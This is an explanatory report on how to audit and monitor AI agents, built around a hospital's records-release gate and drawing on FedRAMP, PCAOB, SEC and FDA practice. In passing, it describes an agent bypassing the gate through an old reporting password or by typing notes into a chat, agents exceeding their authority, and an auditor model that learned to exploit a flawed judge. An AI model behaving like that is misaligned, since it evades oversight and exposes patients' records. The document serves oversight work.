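Even in reporting, the parts that need more judgement have been harder to share. In the second UK pilot, which covered accounting data, programmers sometimes could not code the link between two terms unambiguously. Accountants also adjust totals manually, and central code can't reproduce those adjustments. ISDA's model divides a report into what the firm reports, whether it has to report and when. All the firms interviewed had to write their own logic for whether they have to report, which depends on the type of firm, the product and the jurisdiction. That resembles the hospital's problem of working out whether a request counts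 as treatment or payment.

A hospital association could still copy much of ISDA's procedure. Its members could agree on how to encode coverage dates, the ban on sending entire charts without justification, and the special treatment of psychotherapy notes. HHS could review the result. The members could also agree on which records insurers routinely need for a common claim, such as a hip replacement. Each hospital would still have to supply accurate attributes, and someone would have to judge requests that fit none of the agreed types.

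## Turning gate decisions into records an assessor can examine

Suppose that in 2027 HHS asks the hospital about notes it sent to an insurer the previous October. By then the hospital may have rewritten its policy, the patient may have changed insurers, and nobody will remember the request. The hospital needs a decision record that lets an outsider work out what the gate did and check it against the policy in force at the time.

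### What a decision record holds

The record of one release could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call number | 88213, which the records system also stores |
| Request | `ReleaseRecords`, patient 40718, notes from March 1 to May 31, 2026 |
| Attributes and their sources | `verified`: true (login system); `purpose`: "payment" (clerk's form); coverage: January 1 to December 31, 2026 (enrollment records); `entireChart`: false (calculated from the chart) |
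| Policy version | Hash of the policy and schema |
| Result | Allow, under Rule 1, with the gate enforcing |
| Time | October 6, 2026, 10:14:07, with time zone |
| Responsible people | The clerk who asked; the privacy officer who approved this policy version |

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. A hash therefore identifies the policy better than a label like "version 12", which someone could leave unchanged while editing the policy. To replay the decision, an assessor retrieves the policy with the recorded hash, runs Cedar on the stored attributes and compares the answer with the stored result.

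The record has to include the attribute values because databases change. If the insurer corrects the patient's coverage dates in November, a replay using current enrollment data might return "deny" for a release that the gate properly allowed in October. The assessor also needs the sources of those values, because a successful replay shows only that the engine applied the policy to them correctly. Checking whether the coverage dates were right requires the enrollment records.

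*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for such records. Each receipt is a signed record of a decision and must include the time, a hash of the action, a hash of a policy that the firm still keeps, and a reason code if the gate refused the call. A system that never evaluated a policy must write "observation" instead of "allow", so that a missing check isn't mistaken for a passed one.

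The proposal doesn't cover everything the hospital needs. It has no required field for the attributes, so the hospital would have to store them with the request. The issuer of a receipt must be a legal entity, not a person, so the privacy officer's name would also have to go elsewhere, most naturally in the policy's approval history. The proposal is one person's internet draft, not a standard, and the May 2026 version expired on December 2, 2026. It maps its fields to a long list of laws, including the HIPAA Security Rule, but this mapping is the author's interpretation and doesn't bind any regulator.

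### Could someone have altered the record?

Each receipt in the draft contains the hash of the one before it. If an employee changes the coverage dates in receipt 5,000, its hash no longer matches the copy in receipt 5,001. Updating that copy would change the hash of receipt 5,001, so the employee would have to alter every later receipt too. They would also need the signing key to make the altered receipts look genuine, because each one is digitally signed.

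However, somebody at the hospital has that key and could rewrite the whole chain, so the draft requires a timestamp from outside the firm. A timestamping service can sign the receipt's hash, or the firm can commit the hash to the Bitcoin blockchain through OpenTimestamps. A rewritten receipt would not match its original timestamp. A firm that uses a timestamping service must get the signature immediately, but one that uses only the blockchain has up to seven days, so it could still rewrite its most recent receipts.

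An assessor can test integrity by recalculating the hashes and checking the timestamps, and by changing one entry in a copy of the log to see whether the verification software detects the change. Some mismatches will have causes other than tampering. Gomes Marques points out that common software in Python, Go and Java can write the same decimal number in different ways, which produces different hashes. The draft therefore bans ordinary decimal numbers from hashed data, so a bank would store $10.50 as text.

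These checks detect changes made to a record after the gate wrote it, but not a record that was false from the start or an action that nobody recorded.

### Did the log capture every action?

Deleting a receipt from the middle of a chain breaks the chain, but an action that bypasses the gate never gets a receipt, so the chain stays intact. To find such an action, the assessor needs a second log that the gate doesn't write. The hospital's records system could keep one that lists every export of notes under the agent's accounts, including exports made with a database password.

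Here is an illustrative reconciliation for October. The gate allowed 11,650 releases, and the records system logged 11,650 exports. The totals agree exactly, but matching the entries by call number gives a different picture:

| Gate log | Records system's log | Number | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Exported the same dates | 11,633 | |
| Allowed | Exported different dates | 5 | The tool rounded dates out to whole months |
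| Allowed | No export | 12 | The records system was down |
| Denied | Exported | 3 | An engineer left the gate in log-only mode after an update |
| No entry | Exported | 9 | The agent used an old reporting password |

The 12 allowed releases that never happened and the 12 exports that the gate never allowed cancel out in the totals. Another five exports covered dates that the gate had not approved. In all, 17 of the 11,650 exports, or about 1 in 700, lack a matching permission. For those 17, the hospital can't use its gate to show that the policy permitted what the agent did (the premise A ⊆ S). Some may still have been lawful, so a person has to examine each one.

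The reconciliation depends on the quality of the second log. If the same gateway wrote both logs, both would miss an export that avoided the gateway. The assessor should ask who can edit the records system's log and whether it covers every way of exporting notes. Running test exports through each known route, including the old password, would show whether both logs work as the hospital expects. Neither log would show a patient's request that the agent ignored.

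### Deciding in advance what to record

A firm that decides what to log only after an investigation begins will probably find something missing. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file that sets out an agent's rules and the evidence each rule requires. A rule can allow an action, deny it or, unlike in Cedar, require escalation to someone else. The file also states how long the firm keeps its logs, how often someone reviews them, who approved each exception and when it expires.

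A validator checks each card for missing parts and contradictions. For example, if a card says that the hospital deletes logs after 30 days but reviews them every 90, the validator rejects it because most of the logs would be gone before the review. The validator can't tell whether the rules match the law. Mavračić's worked examples from finance, health care and defense show that the format can express rules for those fields, but not that it improves compliance.

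*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) went further and tested its checks on working systems. The framework, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, turns requirements of the EU's AI Act into 43 criteria that software can check, grouped into six modules written in Rego, another policy language. The checks cover a whole AI system, including its data, robustness and logs, whereas the hospital's gate covers individual tool calls. The results go into an evidence store indexed by article of the Act.

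The framework also records the choices made in interpreting vague legal terms. The Act requires "appropriate" levels of robustness, which a program can't test directly. Paul and Nandy set the minimum score for deployment at either a fixed floor or the system's baseline score minus a permitted drop, whichever is higher. If the floor is 0.80, the baseline 0.90 and the permitted drop 0.03, the system must score at least 0.87. The evidence store holds each number with its source, so an assessor who thinks 0.03 is too generous can see where it came from and challenge it.

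In two deployments, an advisory chatbot and a content generator, the checks reproduced all 12 findings of a manual expert audit and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is encouraging, but 12 findings is a small sample, and the comparison can't show whether the checks catch problems that the experts missed. A firm would also want to know how many false alarms the checks raise before letting them replace an audit.

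### Checking old actions against a new policy

A firm may need to apply a new policy to old conduct. Suppose the hospital's lawyers conclude in 2027 that its policy had allowed the release of too many notes summarizing earlier treatment. If the decision records include every attribute that the corrected policy uses, the hospital can run that policy over the old records and list the releases that would have been blocked. If nobody recorded whether a note contained such a summary, the hospital has to go back to the full transcripts of what the agent read, wrote and did.

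Having a language model reread every transcript for every new question takes a lot of compute. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that takes less. One model reads each transcript once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did. This model never sees a policy, so the ledger isn't tailored to any question. A second model later uses only the ledger to check whether the agent complied with each new policy, which is written in plain English.

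The team tested this on 900 agent transcripts from three benchmarks, with eight sets of policies. The model reading ledgers was significantly more accurate than the same model rereading transcripts on four sets, and the other four showed no significant difference. Checking eight policies on one of the benchmarks took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per transcript, including those used to write the ledger, while rereading took 240,000. For a single policy, rereading used slightly fewer tokens.

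On two of the benchmarks, the largest gains were for policies that described an action in plain words without naming the tool. Ledgers also helped with some policies that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. On one benchmark's policies of this kind, the ledger method scored 0.777 for accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.713 for a much larger model rereading the transcripts. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag at most 10 percent of compliant transcripts, the ledger method caught only 60 percent of violations. An assessor could use a method like this to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to certify that the rest were compliant.

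The ledgers did worse when the evidence was in long files or in the wording of messages. They also sometimes failed to record whether the user or the agent had taken an action. At the hospital, a ledger might therefore miss an agent typing a patient's notes into a chat, which is also one way to bypass the gate. For policies about a single action, a simple script that listed each tool call and its arguments scored slightly higher than the ledgers on two of the benchmarks.

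Any fact the ledger leaves out is missing from every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise firms to keep the original transcripts and have a person read them before any serious decision. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the model writing the ledger.

### FedRAMP 20x

The US Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) comes closest to officially accepting machine-generated evidence. It assesses the security of cloud services so that federal agencies can share the results instead of each repeating the work. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by a participant in the first pilot of a new process, FedRAMP 20x, describes the older process, known as Rev5. Under Rev5, a provider writes a security plan that often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages, and an outside assessor examines the service once a year.

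Congress had required a way to automate security assessments, and in an April 2025 draft FedRAMP concluded that producing and reviewing documents automatically would not be enough. It replaced most of the narrative with Key Security Indicators, short statements of the outcomes a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP intended each indicator to be judged true or false, with reasonable evidence to support the answer. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators under ten themes. One indicator is that the provider logs and monitors changes to the service, and another calls for centralized, tamper-resistant logging.

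The provider chooses how to demonstrate each indicator. According to FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026), the provider explains its measures in a Security Decision Record, which must show its version, when it was last updated and the source of that update.

### What happened in the pilots

The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and drew 26 complete submissions, 13 of which FedRAMP reviewed in that time. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes that the indicators could demonstrate security in near real time, but that independent assessment "would need to change entirely". It describes submissions ranging from extremely good to "terribly confusing". The program's director, Pete Waterman, said that too many were "not good enough", MeriTalk reported.

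Teuscher led several of the submissions. Software collected most of the evidence directly from the cloud systems and displayed it on live dashboards. The work needed only one or two full-time engineers, but this may not be typical, because the team used AI tools and could build on earlier audits, and Teuscher had worked for a company that sells compliance software. Teuscher argues that providers should aim for an accurate, continuous assessment rather than a perfect score, since agencies need to know about weaknesses to decide whether they can accept them.

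The second pilot, from November 2025 to March 2026, tested the approach at a higher security level. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to repeat their checks of machines every three or seven days, depending on the level, and their other checks every three months. Assessors could not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to test the process that produced them. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorized the first services on March 6, 2026, and six more providers by April 27. In its review of the pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

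### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP 20x stopped being a pilot in June 2026, when the program published its Consolidated Rules. Most of the dates below come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The July date comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), and the last date comes from the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

| Date | Change |
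|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | The rules take effect for new 20x certifications |
| August 3, 2026 | Applications open for Class A |
| August 31, 2026 | Applications open for Classes B and C |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory for everyone, including providers with Rev5 certifications |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| End of 2028 | Rev5 status expected to end |

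Class C is the closest to the old "moderate" level, and the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn it through the full 20x process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). A pilot for Class D is still to come.

Class C providers need an independent assessment of every indicator at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires evidence of both implementation and effectiveness. If a provider's documents say that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the provider has to show that the firewall rules are in place and that the traffic is blocked. The hospital could show implementation with the policy's hash and the gate's settings, and use the reconciliation to help show effectiveness. In October, the settings might have looked fine on the day an assessor checked, but the reconciliation found three exports that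 had gone through even though the gate denied them.

### From source data to a green light

FedRAMP also publishes guidance for assessors, which warns that "Automation is not proof by itself." A green status on a dashboard can hide missing accounts, a faulty connection between systems or a manual step that nobody performed. The guidance therefore tells assessors to use seven questions to trace important results from the source data to the final report.

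Suppose the hospital's dashboard shows a green light whenever the gate's monthly total of allowed releases equals the records system's total of exports. The light would have been green in October. The seven questions, slightly shortened, would have exposed the problem:

| Question | Answer at the hospital |
|---|---|
| What is in scope? | All exports of notes under the agent's accounts |
| Where does the data come from? | The gate's log and the records system's log |
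| How is it collected and transformed? | A script copies both logs each night and counts the entries |
| What produces the result? | A comparison of the two totals |
| What counts as failure? | Unequal totals |
| What happens after a failure? | The privacy officer gets an alert |
| Does the report preserve the result and its context? | No, it shows only the color |

The data and the scope are fine, but the definition of failure is wrong. Any unmatched entry should count as a failure. An assessor could not learn this from the dashboard alone, so the guidance expects assessors to review code, test connections and talk to engineers.

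After the hospital corrects the script, the light will turn red more often, which is an improvement. According to the guidance, a failing indicator may likewise mean that a sound check has found a real weakness. If assessors treated every red light as a defect in the evidence, providers would have a reason to write checks that never fail.

Assessors may suggest better checks, but they should not design a provider's solution and then certify it. Providers may not change the substance of an assessor's findings. FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service, and each agency decides whether the service's security fits its own use.

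### What a FedRAMP certification covers

Dudley and Burke's (2026) ProPublica investigation, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, found that FedRAMP had approved a large Microsoft cloud product although its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects sensitive data moving between servers. The reviewers gave their verdict in 2024, before 20x began. More automated evidence might have answered some of their questions, but a program can still approve a service when evidence is missing.

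FedRAMP certifies the security of a system, whereas HHS would judge the hospital's conduct under the Privacy Rule. One FedRAMP indicator, which is close to the minimum necessary rule, requires access controls that let each user or device reach only "the resources they need". A provider might measure this by counting permissions that nobody has used for 90 days, and an assessor could judge whether that measure is sensible. But the indicator concerns standing permissions, which the provider can correct and retest. The hospital's duty applies to each disclosure and depends on the insurer's purpose, and a violation is hard to repair once the insurer has the notes.

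The legal effect of certification is similarly limited. Federal guidance quoted in FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* refers to a "statutory presumption" that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, which helps agencies reuse one another's work, but this presumption is about security. If the hospital's gate ran on a certified cloud service, the certification would be some evidence that the service controls access and protects its logs against tampering. The hospital would still have to show that its own gate recorded every release, and its lawyers would have to defend Rule 1.

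## Testing that a control worked all year: lessons from financial audit

The hospital's reconciliation of its two logs covered October. If HHS asks about a release in May, the October figures are little evidence of what the gate was doing then. Financial auditors also have to judge whether a company's controls worked without watching them all year. A control is any procedure or software that prevents or detects errors, such as a requirement that a manager approve large payments. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies, and its standard *AS 2201* sets out how to test controls over financial reporting.

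### Design first, then operation

The auditor tests each important control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control is designed effectively if it would meet the company's objective when people operate it as prescribed, and it operates effectively if it works as designed. Suppose managers must approve payments over $10,000. The design fails if a clerk can split a $15,000 payment in two to avoid approval. Even if the design is sound, the control doesn't operate effectively when the manager approves everything without looking.

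Auditors often start with a walkthrough, following one transaction from beginning to end and questioning staff at each step. At the hospital, an assessor would follow one insurer's request from the clerk's form to the exported notes. This would show where each attribute comes from, and might reveal that the export tool rounds dates out to whole months.

To test operation, the auditor can ask staff about the control, watch it work, inspect documents or perform the control again. The PCAOB lists these from weakest to strongest, and asking is never enough by itself. Replaying a stored request through Cedar performs the control again, so good decision records make the strongest test easy to run. The auditor can't conclude that a control works just because the accounts contain no errors. Similarly, a year without complaints from patients doesn't show that the hospital's gate worked, since perhaps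 no insurer asked for too much.

An auditor's opinion on internal control is about a single date, the end of the company's financial year, and the control may have worked for only part of that year. But an auditor who relies on a control to reduce other work on the accounts needs evidence that it worked for the whole period of reliance. The hospital should aim for this stricter standard, because HHS can ask about a release on any date. If the hospital replaces its policy in January 2027, when the amended Privacy Rule takes effect, an assessor has to test each version for the months it was in force.

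The second premise of the A, S, L argument (S ⊆ L) belongs in the design test, but only if the hospital states its objective as the legal duty. If the objective is only to block releases outside the coverage dates, the gate can pass both tests even if the policy is based on a misreading of the law. An assessor who tests against the duty will probably need the hospital's lawyers to explain their reading. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, covers a similar situation, in which an auditor relies on a company attorney's interpretation of a contract. The auditor has to assess the attorney's expertise, the assumptions behind the interpretation and the company's ability to influence it. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the supporting evidence must be. By that standard, a memo on "minimum necessary" from a lawyer the hospital employs would need a lot of supporting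 evidence.

### Why an automated control needs fewer tests

A person checking 500 invoices may get careless by the 400th. A program with the same code, settings and inputs makes the same decision every time, so one well-chosen test is evidence about all similar cases. Auditors often test a fully automated control just once for each type of transaction.

Under the PCAOB standard, an automated control is generally lower risk only if the company's IT general controls are effective. These govern who can access the system, who can change its programs and how staff run it. For the gate, an assessor would check who can edit the policy, who approves a new version and who can switch off enforcement. The three exports went through in October because an engineer had left the gate in log-only mode, which was a failure of general controls. Cedar had correctly denied all three, so more tests of the policy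 would not have revealed the problem.

Auditors can reuse a test result in later years through "benchmarking". They test the automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years they keep testing the general controls and verify that the automated control hasn't changed. If both checks succeed, they can conclude, without repeating the original tests, that the control still works. One way to verify that the control hasn't changed is to use a report of when the company's programs were last compiled. The hospital has better evidence, because every decision record contains a hash of the policy and schema. It would also need hashes of the Cedar engine, the gateway and the export tool, since a change to any of these could affect what the insurer receives.

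A program can also stop working properly when its surroundings change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control written for a file that contains only positive amounts, which fails once someone posts credits to the account. Rule 1 assumes that each patient has one continuous period of coverage. If a patient leaves an insurer and returns a year later, and the enrollment system supplies only the first start date and the last end date, the gate will allow releases from the gap in coverage. The hash won't change, and Cedar will work as before. A change in the law has the same effect. If the amended Privacy Rule requires a different policy, an unchanged hash in February 2027 is evidence that the hospital hasn't updated its policy.

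### What a sample can show

When a control depends on a person's judgement, the auditor has to test many cases. Suppose the control fails in a share p of cases, and the auditor tests n cases chosen at random. The chance of finding no failures is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a clean sample is unlikely. The auditor picks a small probability α, such as 5 percent for 95 percent confidence, and finds the p at which a clean sample would have only that chance of occurring:

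p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. The first two rows below use common audit sample sizes.

| Tests, with no failures | Confidence | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 8.8% |
| 60 | 95% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

A single failure in the sample of 60 would raise the bound from 4.9 to 7.7 percent.

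Samples this small often miss rare failures. In October, 17 of the hospital's 11,650 exports lacked a matching permission. A random sample of 60 exports would have had about a 92 percent chance of missing all 17, and the assessor would have needed to sample roughly 1,900 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. Matching the complete logs found all 17. PCAOB guidance on evidence allows auditors to test every item when they can automate the procedure effectively, and replaying 11,650 Cedar decisions is easy to automate. Sampling is more useful for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether the insurer really wanted the notes for payment.

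The formula works only if the auditor chooses cases at random from a complete list. Auditors have to test whether the company's list is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. They may also pick out suspicious cases, but they can't project those results to the rest. The assessor should spread the tests over the year because failures can cluster. If the gate was off for one afternoon, a sample from any other day will miss it.

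Under AS 2201, a financial control can be effective without working every time, because auditors seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material errors. One missed approval rarely matters to a company's investors, but a wrongful release matters to the patient even if it happens only once, and it may violate the Privacy Rule. So finding the gate effective doesn't show that any particular release was lawful.

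### Which parts of the agent need repeated tests

The hospital's gate combines fixed software with facts from people, databases and possibly another model, so different parts need different tests:

| Part | What could make it go wrong | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar engine and policy | A new version or setting | Test each rule, then verify hashes and settings all year |
| `verified`, from the login system | A software change, or a wrong entry in the list of insurers | Test the login check once, and test who can edit the list |
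| Coverage dates | New data every day | Compare a sample with the insurers' records |
| Purpose, from the clerk's form | A mistaken or dishonest clerk | Follow up a sample with the insurers |
| A reviewer's approval | Haste or poor judgement | Have a second reviewer repeat a sample |
| A label supplied by a model | Unfamiliar wording, or a change in the model | Check a random sample regularly, and after every known change |

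If insurers send the coverage dates electronically, a recent change to AS 1105 is a useful guide. The change applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls over it.

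The last row of the table needs the most work. Suppose the hospital's lawyers decide that a reviewer must see any note that summarizes treatment from before the patient's coverage began. Comparing dates won't identify such notes, so the hospital has a language model label each proposed release, and the gate blocks those labeled as containing earlier treatment. Replaying the decisions can't test these labels, because the replay reuses the stored labels.

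If a lawyer checks 60 random labels and finds no mistakes, up to 4.9 percent of all labels could still be wrong. In a month with 11,650 releases, that would be about 570. The lawyer should mainly sample releases that the model labeled as safe, since the gate lets those through.

Benchmarking won't work for these labels. A hospital that uses a model over the internet often can't verify that the model is unchanged. Simpson and colleagues found that one model's answers shifted within a month with no announcement. Running a fixed copy of a model would solve that problem, but notes are worded differently, so a correct label on one note is weak evidence about the next. The hospital has to keep sampling the labels for as long as the gate depends on them.

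### Reports on a vendor's controls

The hospital might rent its gate from a cloud company, whose systems the hospital's own assessor can't easily inspect. Companies that outsource their payroll have the same difficulty. Vendors usually solve this by hiring an auditor, whose report all of their customers can use. A Type I report covers the design of the vendor's controls at one date. A Type II report also describes tests of those controls over a period, with the results and an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. According to the PCAOB, a report without such tests provides no evidence of operating effectiveness, so a Type I report can't show that the gate worked all year.

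When reading a Type II report, the hospital's assessor should also check which controls the vendor's auditor tested, what problems the auditor found and which months the tests covered. If the report ends in September, the assessor has to find out what the vendor changed from October to December.

Some reports state that the vendor's controls will achieve their objectives only if customers apply certain controls of their own. The assessor then has to check that the hospital applies them. The vendor of a gate can reasonably promise that its engine will apply whatever policy the customer loads and log each decision. The hospital is responsible for the rest, including the policy itself and any other routes to the records. The nine exports made with an old reporting password in October could have happened even if the vendor's Type II report listed no exceptions.

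### A model that poses as a customer

Replaying decisions tests the gate, but not what the agent writes to people. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the auditor, to find broken rules by posing as a customer of a flight-booking agent. The agent is supposed to follow 20 rules, such as quoting prices in US dollars and getting explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. The auditor sees only the agent's replies, but checking software reads the whole transcript, including tool calls, and flags any broken rules. During training, the auditor earns full credit the first time the agent breaks a given rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that, which encourages it to look for new kinds of breach.

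In 50 test conversations, the best trained auditor models exposed breaches of 12 of the 20 rules. An untrained model several times larger exposed 7, and a fixed script exposed 1. In one conversation, the auditor model requested a flight and gave a destination but no departure airport. The agent correctly asked for the departure airport, but it also ran a search without one, which broke a rule in a way no customer could have seen.

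One of the 12 breaches was a false alarm. For four rules, the checking software used another language model as a judge. When two members of the team labeled 208 of these cases by hand, the judge agreed with them on only 39.6 percent. None of the confirmation-rule breaches it reported were real. One auditor model had learned during training to exploit this mistake, and its reported breaches of that rule rose from 133 to 302. After Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with fixed checks, the best of the trained models had found breaches of 11 rules, and the untrained model's total stayed at 7. An assessor who uses a model as a judge therefore has to test it as carefully as a model that supplies attributes.

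Some rules went untested because the agent rarely did anything consequential. More than 90 percent of its tool calls were searches. In one conversation the auditor model kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never tried to book them, so the passenger limit never applied. A cooperative simulated customer, which tried to complete bookings, exposed 12 rules under the fixed checks, one more than the trained models. An assessor should use both kinds of customer, and should count a rule as tested only if the agent reached a situation where it could have broken the rule.

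The hospital can test its gate without a conversation by sending forbidden tool calls directly to a test copy. An auditor model would be more useful for finding out whether an insurer's clerk can persuade the agent to type a patient's notes into a chat. The results can't go into the sampling formula, because the auditor model looks for conversations likely to fail. Breaches of 11 out of 20 rules don't mean that the agent breaks a rule in 55 percent of its conversations with real customers.

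### A gate required by law

US securities law requires a gate for stock orders, although the Privacy Rule doesn't require the hospital to have one. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be errors or duplicates. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

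The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed stocks (SEC, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which is the source for the facts below.

1. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, which ran on eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
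2. The eighth server still had the code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag that had once activated this function.
3. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and never retested the function.
4. On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
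5. After the market opened, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which caused those to malfunction too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but its checks between the router and the market were inadequate. An account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and someone who knew the limits had to be watching the screen. A gate has to come after any software that can change an action. The hospital has a similar, smaller problem because its export tool can change the dates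 after the gate has approved them.

The failure also shows the danger of testing an automated control only once. A test order sent to any of the seven updated servers would have passed. One test is enough only if every copy of the program is the same, which Knight could have checked by comparing hashes across all eight servers. If the hospital's gate runs on several servers, its assessor should compare their hashes too.

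### What Knight's certification showed

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the assessment largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In audit terms, Knight had tested whether its controls operated as intended but not properly tested whether their design was adequate.

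In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certification that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than the required certification that its controls and procedures complied. The SEC found the certification defective, even though the wording was an honest drafting error and the chief executive believed it certified compliance. A correctly worded certification would still have been untrue, because the SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the loss. The certification showed who had taken responsibility and what that person believed, but it was poor evidence about the controls.

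The settlement required stronger evidence. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It then had to carry out the consultant's recommendations and have the consultant certify that the controls were reasonably designed. Within 180 days of that certification, the consultant had to review how Knight was implementing and enforcing the new controls.

### FINRA's advice on agents

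The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, has begun to publish advice on AI agents. In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert warned that agents may exceed their authority and that their multistep reasoning can make results hard to trace. The post created no new requirements. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had already interpreted FINRA's previous annual report to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight or quality-control testing when firms use generative AI.

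FINRA published its latest annual report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that a quarter of member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In the report, FINRA suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. If a broker with market access lets an agent trade anyway, the Market Access Rule applies to the agent's orders as it does to any other.

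## Showing that software fits its use, and keeping it so: lessons from medical devices

Knight's compliance department confirmed that the firm's controls worked as intended but never properly examined whether they were adequate. Makers of medical devices have to show both things about their software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, uses "verification" for showing that the software meets its specification and "validation" for showing that the specification meets the user's need.

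### Verification and validation

FDA's 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*, calls for verification in each phase of development, to check that the phase's output meets all the requirements for that phase. Methods include testing, inspecting code and documents, and analyzing a program without running it. Validation requires evidence that the specification fits the users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently meet the specification.

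The hospital's Rule 1 could pass verification and fail validation. The specification requires it to block any release of notes from outside the patient's coverage dates, and well-chosen test requests could show that it does. But the rule also blocks older notes that a patient's new insurer may have good reason to see. Tests based on the specification would not reveal this problem, because the specification itself is wrong. The hospital has to talk to the staff who handle preauthorizations, or study the requests that the gate blocks, to discover it.

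In the A, S, L argument, verifying the gate supports the first premise (A ⊆ S), and validation is closer to the second (S ⊆ L). But a gate can meet users' needs without obeying the law, since an insurer's clerk might be happy with one that releases too much. The hospital therefore has to include its legal duty in its statement of what the gate is for.

FDA considers testing necessary but usually not enough. According to RegDesk, a consultancy that summarized the 2002 guidance, testing can't find every defect, and some software is too complex to test fully. FDA therefore wants makers to focus on preventing defects. According to the copy of the guidance on ComplianceOnline, staff who did not work on the design can review it, and the maker remains responsible for showing that the software is valid.

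Both reasons apply even more strongly to an agent, because people can phrase a request in endless ways. A gate is a form of prevention, since it limits what the agent can do regardless of the phrasing.

### FDA's steps for factory software

A newer FDA document, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, covers software that device makers use to produce devices or run their quality systems. FDA issued it on February 3, 2026, replacing a version from September 2025. It explicitly includes bots, automatic workflows and AI tools, but excludes software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that diagnoses disease. Its recommendations are not binding, but device makers are legally required to validate the software it covers for its intended use.

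FDA recommends four steps.

The maker **identifies the intended use** of each function separately, because one program can have several uses. FDA's example is a spreadsheet in a factory that cures a material with heat. If staff only type in times and temperatures, the maker may need to do little beyond assessing the vendor and installing the program properly. If the maker adds a formula that checks whether the curing process is working, that formula may need its own validation.

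To assess the risk, the maker lists reasonably foreseeable failures, such as a power cut, even if they are unlikely. A function poses a "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

One of FDA's examples is a program that orders materials and sends them to the production line. The program is high risk if it also checks the materials before use, but not if a qualified person checks them, because that person should reject a wrong delivery. A firm using agents can therefore change its software's risk category by removing a human reviewer, even if nobody edits the software.

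**Assurance activities should match the risk.** For a high-risk function, a device maker may use scripted tests, which have written steps and expected results. For other functions, it may let an experienced tester explore the software or guess where it will fail. The maker can do less of its own testing if it has good evidence from the vendor, or if a later inspection would catch an error.

Manufacturers should keep a record of the intended use, the result of the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when. The FDA prefers system logs and audit trails to paper copies and screenshots, and advises against collecting more evidence than the risk requires.

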